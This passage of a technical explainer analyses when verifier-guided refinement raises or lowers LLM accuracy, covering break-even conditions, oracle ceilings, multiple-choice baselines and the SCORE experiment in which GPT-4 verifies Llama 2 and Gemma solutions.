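With the same verifier and refiner, the weaker solver gains almost six points and the stronger one loses four. The stronger solver loses points because it has few errors to fix and many correct answers that refinement could make wrong.

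### The break-even condition

Refinement raises accuracy when (1 − a)·d·g is larger than a·f·b. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)·f·g gives the break-even condition:

d/f > a·b / ((1 − a)·g)

The left side describes the verifier, while the right side contains b/g, which describes the refiner, and a/(1 − a), the odds that the solver is right. Those odds are 0.67 at 40% accuracy and 9 at 90%, so the verifier has to be much better as the solver improves. In the next table, d stays at 0.9, g at 0.15 and b at 0.6.

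| Initial accuracy | Smallest d/f that avoids a loss | Highest false-alarm rate that avoids a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.7 | 33.8% |
| 60% | 6 | 15.0% |
| 75% | 12 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 36 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 76 | 1.2% |

Refinement helps a solver with 40% accuracy as long as the verifier wrongly flags no more than a third of its correct solutions. At 90% accuracy, refinement makes results worse once that share passes 2.5%. Below about 18% accuracy, this refiner would help even if the verifier flagged every correct solution.

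In practice, the other rates would change with the solver. Stronger solvers' mistakes are harder to catch. If d fell to 0.5 for the solver at 90%, the limit would drop from 2.5% to 1.4%. But a stronger model that also does the refining may be less likely to abandon a correct answer when the verifier rejects it. With d back at 0.9 and a break rate of 0.2, the limit would be 7.5%.

Zhang's study of 29 open models revising their own answers includes a good example of this base-rate effect. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its correct ones wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version, tested on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers but made only 5.4% of its correct ones wrong. Yet the small model gained 25.5 points and the large one lost 1.1, because the small model started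 at 17.4% accuracy and the large one at 89.3%. The tasks differ, and the small model's starting accuracy is suspiciously low, but the arithmetic holds regardless. At the small model's rates, revision would reduce accuracy for any model that started above about 65%.

The condition is simpler to state in terms of odds. *Odds Law (2026)* proves that when a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by a fixed factor, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. By the same reasoning, a flag multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by d/f, which is 9 in the example. For the solver at 40%, those odds go from 600:400 to 540:40. For the solver at 90%, they go from 100:900 to 90:90, so half of the flagged solutions are correct. Refinement raises accuracy when the odds after flagging exceed b/g, here 4 to 1, which means that more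 than 80% of the flagged solutions must be wrong, whatever the solver's accuracy. Checking a sample of flagged solutions gives an estimate of that share.

A verifier can also do worse than revising every answer, which is equivalent to setting d and f to 1. It does better only if the damage it prevents, a·(1 − f)·b, exceeds the repairs it blocks, (1 − a)·(1 − d)·g. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier picked raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only the classifier's picks left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm that every classifier's training and test examples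 were separate.

### Why equal F1 scores can hide different gains

F1 does not depend on the refiner. Suppose two verifiers check the 1,000 solutions from the solver with 40% accuracy. An eager verifier flags 540 of the 600 wrong solutions and 120 of the 400 correct ones. A cautious verifier flags 450 wrong solutions and no correct ones. Both have an F1 of 85.7% for detecting wrong solutions. The table shows the net gain in correct answers for each verifier with two different refiners.

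| Refiner | Eager verifier | Cautious verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes 15%, breaks 60% | +9 | +67.5 |
| Fixes 60%, breaks 10% | +312 | +270 |

The cautious verifier does far better with the poor refiner, but the eager one does better with the good refiner. Compared with perfect verification, each missed error lowers the expected number of correct answers by g, and each false alarm lowers it by b. With the poor refiner, a false alarm therefore does four times as much harm as a miss.

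Zhang and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for flags and acceptances, but verifiers with the same average can still produce different gains. A cautious verifier that flagged 407 wrong solutions and no correct ones would match the eager verifier's average of 80.7%, but with the poor refiner it would gain 61 answers, compared with 9 for the eager verifier.

In other uses of a verifier, accepting wrong solutions can do more harm than rejecting correct ones. *The Verifier is the Curriculum (2026)* studied code models that train on their own programs after a verifier has filtered them. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs had almost no effect on the trained model (−0.03 points), because other correct programs could take their place in the training set. Letting in wrong programs at a false-positive setting of one quarter lowered its score by 1.58 points. A verifier tuned for filtering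 training data would reject solutions too readily to suit a weak refiner.

### Measured rates

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation and measures its main terms. Their system checks a model's scientific claims, such as the formula of a compound, against databases. If a claim fails, the model answers again, this time given the database value. For molecular formulas, 22% of the initial claims were wrong. The system caught 82% of these errors and repaired 97% of the ones it caught, which should leave an error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. The actual rate was about 4%.

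The calculation leaves out damage to correct claims, on the assumption that there was hardly any. But by the paper's own counts, the procedure corrected 86 of the 444 claims and spoiled 6. The spoiled claims account for 1.4 percentage points of the 4% error that remained. The prediction was still close because a second discrepancy offset this one. About 88% of the wrong claims ended up correct, while the measured rates imply only 80%. The corrected run generated its answers afresh, so the model probably changed some that had not been flagged.

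Across three kinds of claim, the fix rate ranged only from 80% to 97%, while the detection rate ranged from 19% to 94%. Polat and colleagues concluded that detection is the bottleneck. That conclusion makes sense for a refiner that receives the right value along with the flag and mostly has to copy it. The results are weaker evidence about a small model that is told only that its solution is wrong.

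One of their own experiments shows the difference. For formation energies (the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms), they added a detector that flags a claim when the model gives different answers on repeated attempts, but cannot supply a reference value. Detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve, and only 46% of the claims regenerated this way were correct. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, so for that model d/f was about 1 and a flag carried almost no information.

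The loss at high accuracy also appeared. On 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started at 100%, so the repair term was zero and refinement could only lower their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 lost one constant, ending at 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 lost two, ending at 94.3%. These losses are too small to be statistically significant, but all came from false alarms. They disappeared after the researchers corrected an outdated convention in the reference data.

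### The two-rate versions

Many experiments have no separate verifier, so researchers measure only the combined effect of flagging and rewriting. The share of wrong answers that a round corrects corresponds to d·g, and the share of correct answers that it spoils corresponds to f·b. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls these the correction and corruption rates. For a net gain, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate when initial accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. Because the correction rate cannot exceed 100%, a round that starts at 95% accuracy and spoils more than 1 in 19 correct answers must lower accuracy.

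In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's solutions. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after reading Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 correct ones wrong the second time. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after reading Llama's solutions. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 of its 173 correct ones wrong. Mistral had the better helper, but its lower starting accuracy also contributed to its gain. A model that started at 34.6% and changed its wrong and correct answers at the same rates as Llama would have gained 16 points.

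Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had a net loss of 8 correct answers on GSM8K. Reitich points out that it could have spoiled 8 and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all 9 of its errors.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already split self-correction this way in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their *Confidence Level* is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and their *Critique Score* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B had a Confidence Level of 91.7% and a Critique Score of 44.9%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its correct answers (96.8%) but fixed only 23.9% of its few errors, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

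They also changed the prompt for Llama 3 8B. A prompt that encouraged confidence gave an average Confidence Level of 96.2% and an average Critique Score of 14.6% over three benchmarks, while a critical prompt gave 67.8% and 48.7%. Which prompt is better depends on the starting accuracy. If these averages applied to a solver with 40% accuracy, the critical prompt would raise accuracy by 16 points and the confident one by 7. At 70%, the critical prompt would lower it by 8 points, while the confident one would still raise it by almost 2.

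Other papers have reached the same equation under different names. Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* treats repeated revision as a feedback loop and recommends revising again only when the ratio of the two rates exceeds a/(1 − a). *The One-Pixel of Reasoning (2026)* applies the equation to teams of AI agents that revise a shared answer.

| Source | Wrong answers put right (d·g) | Correct answers spoiled (f·b) |
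|---|---|---|
| Polat and colleagues | Detection recall × repair success | False-positive rate × regeneration-break rate |
| Reitich | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
| Zhang | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
| Yang and colleagues | Critique Score | 1 − Confidence Level |
| Liu and Meng | Error Correction Rate | Error Introduction Rate |
| *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* | Recovery | Contamination |

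### What the averages leave out

The one-round equation is exact when all the rates come from the same run, because it is only a count of the answers in each category. Applying a rate from one run to another verifier, solver or set of problems makes the result a forecast.

The fix rate is the hardest to carry over to another verifier, because it describes only the errors that one verifier caught. Suppose a verifier catches 300 of 600 wrong solutions and the refiner fixes 15% of those 300, or 45. If a better verifier catches all 600, the equation predicts 90 repairs. But the total will be 60 if the refiner can fix only 5% of the errors that the old verifier missed, and 120 if it can fix 25% of them. Such predictions are probably too high in mathematics, because an arithmetic slip is often easy to notice and fix, while a misreading of the problem is hard to notice and hard to fix. They could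 also be too low, since a fluent solution with one small slip might get past the old verifier and still come out right on a second attempt.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested detection and correction separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong and GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5%, but when asked to check and correct their wrong solutions, they fixed similar shares (29.1% and 26.8%). Because this comparison is between models, it doesn't show whether the errors one verifier catches are easier to fix than the ones it misses. The strongest model, from DeepSeek, fixed only 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which would mean that g falls as a rises. The evidence is thin, since the DeepSeek model made 30 errors and the confidence interval for its fix rate runs from 6% to 35%.

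A change in the mix of problems can also make a forecast less accurate. Reitich generated arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations and measured how Mistral's answers changed after it read Llama's solutions. Average rates over all levels predicted Mistral's final accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same. For sets with only one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points.

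The break rate depends on what the refiner reads. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. A break rate measured when the refiner sees only a verdict may therefore not hold when it also sees the verifier's explanation.

### The limit under repeated rounds

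Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the two-rate equation to many rounds by assuming that the rates stay constant. Let r stand for d·g and h for f·b. If accuracy is A before a round, then afterwards it is:

A·(1 − h) + (1 − A)·r

Accuracy stops changing when this equals A, so that the repairs, (1 − A)·r, balance the damage, A·h. Solving for A gives the limit:

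A* = r / (r + h)

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and its limit, A*, by 1 − r − h. This factor is normally between 0 and 1, so accuracy moves steadily towards A*. In Yang and colleagues' notation, A* = CS / (1 − CL + CS), where CS is the Critique Score and CL is the Confidence Level.

The limit does not depend on the initial accuracy. In the imaginary example, r is 0.135 and h is 0.06, so both solvers approach 69.2%. After five rounds, the solver that started at 40% would be at 59.3%, and the one that started at 90% would be at 76.3%. A* is also the break-even accuracy for a single round, so a solver below it gains from revision and a solver above it loses.

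A*, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only for models that start below it. The 2024 rates for GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K give a limit of 88.2%, below its initial score of 93.6%. If those rates held, every further round would lower its score.

If the verifier never raises a false alarm, h is zero and the limit is 100% even for a poor refiner, as long as it sometimes succeeds. The ceiling on a single round, reached with a perfect verifier (d = 1 and f = 0), is a + (1 − a)·g, which is 49% for the solver at 40% with a fix rate of 15%. At a constant fix rate, the same solver would reach 73% after five rounds and 98% after twenty. A refiner that fixed only 1% of errors per round would also reach 98%, after several hundred rounds. The ceiling on one round is therefore a better measure of the refiner than the limit of 100%, which mostly reflects the chance to keep trying until the verifier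 approves.

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models and eight benchmarks over five rounds, asking each model the question again in every round. The predicted curves fitted the results well, and for Llama 3 8B the two rates barely changed between rounds. When they set that model's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, it converged to the same final accuracy. The tests mostly covered self-correction without outside feedback, so they offer less support for predictions about a separate verifier. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* describes its own version of the limit as an extrapolation that assumes constant rates.

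The fix rate will probably fall in later rounds. Suppose a solver gets 400 of 1,000 problems right, and the refiner has an even chance of fixing 180 of the 600 wrong solutions on each attempt and no chance of fixing the other 420. With a perfect verifier, it fixes about 90 in the first round, a rate of 15%, and about 45 of the remaining 510 in the second, a rate of 9%. Accuracy can rise from 40% to at most 58%, whereas it would approach 100% if the fix rate stayed at 15%.

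Li's results fit this pattern for one of the three models, DeepSeek. If each attempt had fixed the same share of the remaining errors as a single attempt did, three attempts would have corrected 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek's. They actually corrected 68%, 61% and 20%. The repeated attempts used a somewhat different procedure, and DeepSeek's figure again comes from only 30 errors, but its remaining errors do seem to have been harder to fix.

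The verifier's mistakes can also persist. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses (2026)* analyses repeated checks by the same verifier when some answers consistently pass more easily than others. In one example, the verifier accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, passing five of them would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 54. If answers vary as the paper assumes, passing five multiplies the odds by only 3.7, and more checks make the odds worse. Similarly, in refinement, a wrong solution that looks convincing can pass in every round, and a correct but unusual one can be wrongly flagged each time.

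Fewer false alarms seem to help in later rounds. *ExeCRE (2026)*, a method for correcting code, discards automatically generated tests from reference programs it rates as unreliable. This greatly reduced the number of correct programs it sent for repair. With GPT-5.2, accuracy kept rising in later rounds, whereas accuracy with an earlier method, ConTested, stayed below the model's initial score. The gains from repetition were much smaller in *Reflection or Re-Generation? (2026)*, which tested up to five passes with several revision strategies on multiple-choice questions. Passes after the first revision added almost no new information.

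## Gold labels as a perfect verifier

An *oracle verifier* uses the gold labels, so it flags every wrong solution and no correct one. Zhang and colleagues treated their results with the oracle verifier as an upper bound for the refiner. The *oracle ceiling* is the accuracy after one round of refinement with an oracle verifier.

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) define an oracle as a function that returns 1 for a correct solution to a problem and 0 for an incorrect one. They use it to score results and assume that it will be unavailable in deployment.

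### Why no other verifier can do better

Suppose the refiner sees only the question and the first solution, and writes the same revision regardless of which verifier flagged the solution. Each problem then has two fixed answers, the first solution and the revision the refiner would write if asked, and the verifier only determines which one is used.

| First solution | Revision | Oracle's choice | Final answer |
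|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | First solution | Correct |
| Correct | Wrong | First solution | Correct |
| Wrong | Correct | Revision | Correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | Revision | Wrong |

The oracle gets a wrong answer only when both answers are wrong, and then no choice would help. No other rule can beat it on any problem, so none can beat it on the whole set. This is true even of rules that use both solutions to choose, although the oracle only checks the first.

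The oracle ceiling therefore equals the *coverage* of the two attempts, the share of problems that at least one of them gets right. In the notation of the one-round equation, it is a + (1 − a)·g, where g is the fix rate over all wrong solutions. A weaker verifier can't exceed this ceiling, even if the errors it catches are unusually easy to fix, because any error that it catches and the refiner fixes is one the refiner would also fix if every wrong solution were flagged.

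Zhang and colleagues' models always picked the most likely next word, so the same input should give the same revision, and the bound holds for each problem. If a refiner picks its words partly at random, the bound holds only on average, and a real verifier could beat the oracle in a single run by luck.

The break rate, the share of correct solutions that the refiner ruins, does not affect the ceiling, because the oracle never sends the refiner a correct solution. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA roughly halved in one round of self-review, but none of that drop would have appeared with an oracle.

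A low ceiling is therefore more conclusive than a high one. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemma to revise its own GSM8K solutions, the oracle raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.7%. No verifier could have gained more than 1.4 points with that refiner. The fine-tuned refiners had much higher ceilings, but a high ceiling only shows that improvement is possible. The *captured share* measures how much of that improvement a real verifier achieves. It is the gain with that verifier divided by the gain with the oracle for the same refiner, and it is negative when the real verifier lowers accuracy.

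### When the bound no longer applies

The proof assumes that the verifier affects only whether the refiner's answer is used. If the verifier also passes on a critique, the refiner may write a better revision. Take the earlier hypothetical solver with 40% accuracy, whose refiner fixes 15% of wrong solutions and breaks 60% of correct ones. Its ceiling is 49%. Suppose critiques raise the fix rate to 40%. A verifier that catches 90% of wrong solutions and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones would then bring accuracy to 59.2%, about ten points above that ceiling. At the extreme, the critique contains a full solution and the refiner copies it, so the final accuracy mostly reflects how well the verifier can solve the problems.

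Two verifiers can agree on the verdict and still differ greatly in how useful their critiques are. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer was 48 and the solution gave 54. Both an untrained verifier and one trained for the task judged the solution incorrect, but the untrained verifier's feedback endorsed the wrong answer, while the trained one pointed to cases the solution had left out. Zhang and colleagues' design uses only the verdict, so the two verifiers would have had the same effect there.

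Just knowing where the error is could help. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one reasoning step at a time. When the oracle marked an answer wrong, the model tried to identify its first wrong step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed when the deletion removed the first error as when it didn't. The researchers used three frontier models to decide where the first error was. Some of the difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easy to fix, but a verifier that reported the location would probably raise the ceiling.

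Further rounds can also raise accuracy above the one-round ceiling, since each round adds another attempt. If the fix rate stays constant, accuracy with an oracle after t rounds is 1 − (1 − g)^t·(1 − a), as Yang and colleagues derive. Even an imperfect verifier can exceed the one-round ceiling. With the verifier from the example above and no critiques, accuracy would reach 50.3% after two rounds, just above the ceiling of 49%. A system that revises several times should be compared with an oracle that has the same number of rounds.

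The ceiling depends on the refiner, so an estimate of how much a better verifier could help applies only to the refiner used. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of training a Llama 2 refiner, and the ceilings on their GSM8K development problems ranged from 43.6% to 49.5%.

### When the label is misleading

Gold labels are a perfect verifier only if the answer key is correct. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 problems, and a strong solver gets 970 right, including those 20. It scores 950, and the oracle flags the other 50 solutions, 20 of which are correct. If the refiner fixes 15 of the 30 real errors and leaves the 20 correct solutions alone, its fix rate appears to be 30% when it is really 50%, and the ceiling appears to be 96.5% when the true accuracy is 98.5%. If the refiner changed a correct answer to match the faulty key, that would count as a repair. For a weak solver with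 600 solutions marked wrong, 20 faulty entries would barely change the measured fix rate.

The oracle's score is still an upper bound on the score measured against the key, because the proof works for any fixed set of labels. But a careful verifier that accepted the 20 correct solutions that the key marks wrong would appear to have missed 20 errors.

A solution can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This seems to have happened in one of the corrections that Samanta and colleagues present as a success. In a table tennis tournament, everyone plays everyone else once. There are twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and the left-handers win 40% more games than the right-handers. How many games are there?

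The model first settled on 8 left-handers and 276 games, which is wrong. Its revision tried 3 left-handers, found that this gave a whole number of wins, and answered 36 games, which is right. But 8 left-handers also gives whole numbers, with 115 wins for the right-handers and 161 for the left-handers. That case is impossible because 8 left-handers take part in only 156 games, so they can't win 161. The revision omits this argument, as the first solution did, and reached the right answer because it tried a smaller number.

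An oracle that checks only the final answer accepts a revision that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. A stricter verifier would reject it, but that rejection would count as a false alarm when scored against the gold labels. If the goal is sound reasoning, the oracle is not an upper bound, because a verifier that flagged lucky solutions could increase the number of sound ones. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained have the same weakness because their training labels also came only from final answers.

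### Multiple choice gives part of the answer away

On a multiple-choice question, the verdict "wrong" eliminates an option. If there were five options, a refiner that switches to one of the remaining four at random is right a quarter of the time. With k options, the random fix rate is 1/(k − 1). On a yes-or-no question, this rate is 100%, so even a refiner that guesses would end up with every answer correct. On an open-ended arithmetic problem, ruling out one number barely narrows the possible answers.

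Zhang and colleagues included a refiner of this kind as a baseline, following Huang and colleagues. The next table compares random switching with their prompted refiners, all using the oracle verifier. RiddleSense contains riddles, and QASC contains science questions that require combining two facts. The fix rates for these two benchmarks are calculated from the accuracy before and after refinement.

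| Refiner | Benchmark | Options | Random switch fixes (%) | Prompted refiner fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | CommonsenseQA | 5 | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemma | RiddleSense | 5 | 25.0 | 12.1 |
| Gemma | QASC | 8 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2 | CommonsenseQA | 5 | 25.0 | 46.2 |
| Llama 2 | QASC | 8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |

On CommonsenseQA, Gemma fixed about 90 of its 400 wrong answers, while switching to a different option at random would fix 100 on average. That difference could be chance, but the difference on RiddleSense is too large to be. Gemma may often have repeated its first answer, which a random switcher never does. Either way, its gain of about seven points on CommonsenseQA is no evidence that it can correct its reasoning. Llama 2 and the fine-tuned refiners did clearly better than random switching.

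Both prompted refiners did much worse on GSM8K, which has no answer options. Gemma fixed 2.1% of its wrong solutions and Llama 2 fixed 4.0%. Eliminating an option may not explain the whole gap, since word problems may also be harder to repair for other reasons.

Random switching also shows how badly a ceiling measured with gold labels can mislead about real verifiers. Llama 2 started at 69.7% on CommonsenseQA, and a random refiner would add 7.6 points with gold labels. GPT-4 caught about 85% of Llama 2's wrong answers there and wrongly flagged about 19% of the correct ones. A random refiner always makes a correct answer wrong, so with GPT-4 as the verifier it would gain 6.4 points by fixing wrong answers and lose 13.2 by changing correct ones, a net loss of almost seven points.

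Each time the oracle rejects a new answer, it reveals more about the correct one. Samanta and colleagues let the oracle send a solution back many times. The accuracy of the smallest model they tested, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, rose from 22% to 63% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, it rose only from 5% to 12%. AIME doesn't seem to have been much harder for this model, because a majority vote over ten of its solutions, without any labels, scored 28% on AIME and 23% on GPQA. A likely reason for the larger gain on GPQA is elimination, since a refiner that never repeated an answer would need at most three corrections to get any GPQA question right.

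Seven of the eight models in that study fixed a larger share of their wrong answers on GPQA than on AIME. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which fixed 25% on GPQA and 28% on AIME. Each benchmark had only 100 problems, so the figures for individual models are rough.

### Gains that depend on knowing the answer

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction first with gold labels and then without them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reviewed their answers with the same prompts in both settings, but with labels, the procedure stopped as soon as an answer matched the key. The models were never told outright that an answer was wrong.

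| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | Up to two rounds with labels (%) | Two rounds without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in every row with labels and fell in every row without them. These are two-round results, so the one-round ceilings would be lower. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its wrong answers over two rounds. If it fixed the same share of its remaining wrong answers in each round, its one-round ceiling would be about 80.5%. Fix rates usually fall after the first round, so the true ceiling is probably between that and the two-round result of 84.3%.

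HotpotQA questions require several facts, and here the models had to answer from memory. The test had only 100 questions, and answers had to match the reference text exactly to count as correct. Some of GPT-4's ten-point gain could therefore have come from rewording answers that were already right.

On CommonsenseQA, the researchers compared the models with random guessing among the options not yet tried. Guessing fixes a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0%. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, and GPT-4 did worse. After four rounds, guessing reaches 100%.

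Earlier papers had reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonsenseQA with the help of labels. Huang and colleagues objected that these gains came from the labels. Nobody has the label for a real mathematics problem, and in a footnote they ask, "If we already know the answer, why do we need to do this?" They made exceptions for code with unit tests and for cases where someone knows the answer but wants to see the reasoning that leads to it.

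The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, calls set-ups with gold labels unrealistic and concludes that they cannot settle any of its three research questions: whether models can correct their best first answers using only their own abilities, whether they can do so with outside information, and whether the results are better than those of other methods. Its checklist for new studies rules out such labels. The survey criticizes one earlier method for stopping when the answer is right, because this hides every case in which the model would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's results on CommonsenseQA support this criticism. It scored 89.7% when the labels protected its right answers and 41.8% when they didn't.

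The survey also lists feedback from stronger models under oracle information, with Zhang and colleagues as its example. This blurs an important difference, because GPT-4 can be asked to judge solutions to new problems, while an answer key exists only for problems that someone has already solved.

The objection is right about papers that present accuracy with labels as a method's performance, but it has much less force against using labels for measurement. The survey's three questions don't include how much a better verifier could add, which is hard to answer without a perfect verifier for comparison. For example, the prompted Gemma refiner on GSM8K has a ceiling of 37.7%, so a researcher should stop looking for a better verifier and improve the refiner. That is useful to know even though nobody would deploy the oracle. The measurement is easiest to misread when the ceiling is high, so it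 should then be reported with the break rate and, for multiple choice, the random baseline.

Samanta and colleagues use the oracle to study correction separately from mistakes in verification. With it, their method raised accuracy by roughly 20 to 40 points over ordinary step-by-step answers, although part of that gain came from the new way of writing solutions rather than from correction. When the models judged their own answers instead, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and accepted 66.9% of right ones on average, and the procedure spoiled 10.9% of right answers while correcting only 6.2% of wrong ones. Most models did gain accuracy when the first answer was kept whenever the process ended without an accepted solution. The paper leaves open whether the method corrects reasoning or mainly benefits from trying again. Tests with the oracle can't settle this, because the oracle accepts a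 right answer however the model reached it.

An oracle can also be compared with a range of weaker verifiers. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested methods for solving programming problems with artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and with an oracle that ran all the available tests. This shows how much each method depends on good verification, which a single comparison with the oracle would miss. In one round of refinement, a verifier that catches half of the wrong solutions and never rejects a correct one captures half of the possible gain, as long as the errors it catches are neither easier nor harder to fix than the rest.

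A budget may cover gold labels for only some problems. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examines this case for systems that use a cheap verifier to save money. When an oracle checked every item, no errors reached users. When it checked a random 40% of items, an error rate of 0.22 remained, because most of the checks fell on items that the cheap verifier could already judge. Buying labels at random for a refinement system would have the same problem. The labels would help more on the kinds of solutions that the verifier tends to get wrong.

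## The experiment with GPT-4 as verifier for Llama 2 and Gemma

When Zhang and colleagues released the first version of their paper in April 2024, most small models that could correct their own reasoning had learned this from critiques and corrections written by larger models. The researchers, from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois at Chicago, wanted to know how much of that help was necessary. They had each small model write its own training material and used GPT-4 only to judge solutions, as a stand-in for a strong verifier.

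The solvers were the chat versions of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Gemma, an open Google model (7 billion parameters). Each solver also refined its own solutions.

### Training the refiner on its own critiques

The training method, SCORE, has the small model attempt each training question ten times and uses the answer key to sort the attempts into right and wrong ones. It then pairs each wrong attempt with each right attempt at the same question, and the model writes one critique per pair. The model sees both solutions, labeled right or wrong, and has to copy out the wrong one step by step, comment on each step, and finish with the correct answer. Because it can see the right solution, the model mostly has to compare two texts, which is easier than finding an error unaided.

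Zhang and colleagues also give a short mathematical argument for this hint. Let q be the question, s⁻ the wrong solution, s⁺ the right one and c a critique, and let M stand for the model's probabilities. The best critique is one that the model is likely to write without a hint and that is likely to lead it to the right solution. It therefore maximises M(c | q, s⁻) · M(s⁺ | q, s⁻, c). Bayes' theorem gives:

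M(c | q, s⁻, s⁺) = M(c | q, s⁻) · M(s⁺ | q, s⁻, c) / M(s⁺ | q, s⁻)

The denominator doesn't depend on the critique, so the critique most likely with the hint is also the best one without it. This assumes that the probabilities come from a single consistent distribution. A language model's probabilities under differently worded prompts may not be consistent, and many of the critiques turned out to be unusable.

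Two filters removed bad critiques. The first discarded any critique that miscopied a step, left a step without feedback, or ended without the correct answer. The second kept a critique only if the small model reached the correct answer when it used the critique to rewrite the wrong solution.

One example in the prompt for this second filter is about Kelly, who has a grocery budget of $65. Her 5 packs of bacon cost $10 in total, and each packet of chicken costs twice as much as a pack of bacon. The wrong solution doubles the $10 to get $20 for a packet of chicken. The critique is that the price of a single pack of bacon has to be calculated first. In the rewritten solution, a pack of bacon costs $2, a packet of chicken costs $4, and Kelly has $5 left.

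| Model | Training set | Critiques written | Passed the first filter | Passed both filters | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 56,843 | 36,337 | 14,499 | 25.5 |
| Llama 2 | CommonsenseQA | 42,705 | 36,436 | 24,511 | 57.4 |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 52,669 | 17,209 | 4,623 | 8.8 |
| Gemma | CommonsenseQA | 40,604 | 35,929 | 12,972 | 31.9 |

The second filter gives an early sign that these models were weak at rewriting. On GSM8K, Llama 2 reached the right answer with only 40% of the critiques that had passed the first filter, and Gemma with 27%. The critiques had been written with access to the correct solution, and the model had already solved each problem at least once in ten attempts. Some of the failures were no doubt due to faulty critiques rather than poor rewriting.

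For the final training, the researchers cut each critique off after the first wrong step. They trained the refiner to take a question and a wrong solution and generate the shortened critique and a corrected solution together. The refiner no longer received the right solution as a hint, because it wouldn't have one in actual use.

This choice of training data has two side effects. A question that the model got wrong in all ten attempts produces no pairs, so the refiner trained only on problems the model had solved at least once. Every solution it was trained to refine contained an error, so it had no examples where the right response was to change nothing.

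### Three verifiers and five benchmarks

The researchers tested the SCORE refiner for one round with three verifiers: the *self-verifier* (the classifier they had trained from the small model), GPT-4 and the gold labels.

For comparison, they also tested the small model without any training, prompting it to judge and revise its own solutions.

The researchers trained models only on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. To see whether the skill carried over to new material, they also tested the GSM8K models on the 181 MATH problems and the CommonsenseQA models on QASC and RiddleSense. The table gives final accuracies in percent. The last column is GPT-4's captured share, which is the gain with GPT-4 as verifier divided by the gain with gold labels.

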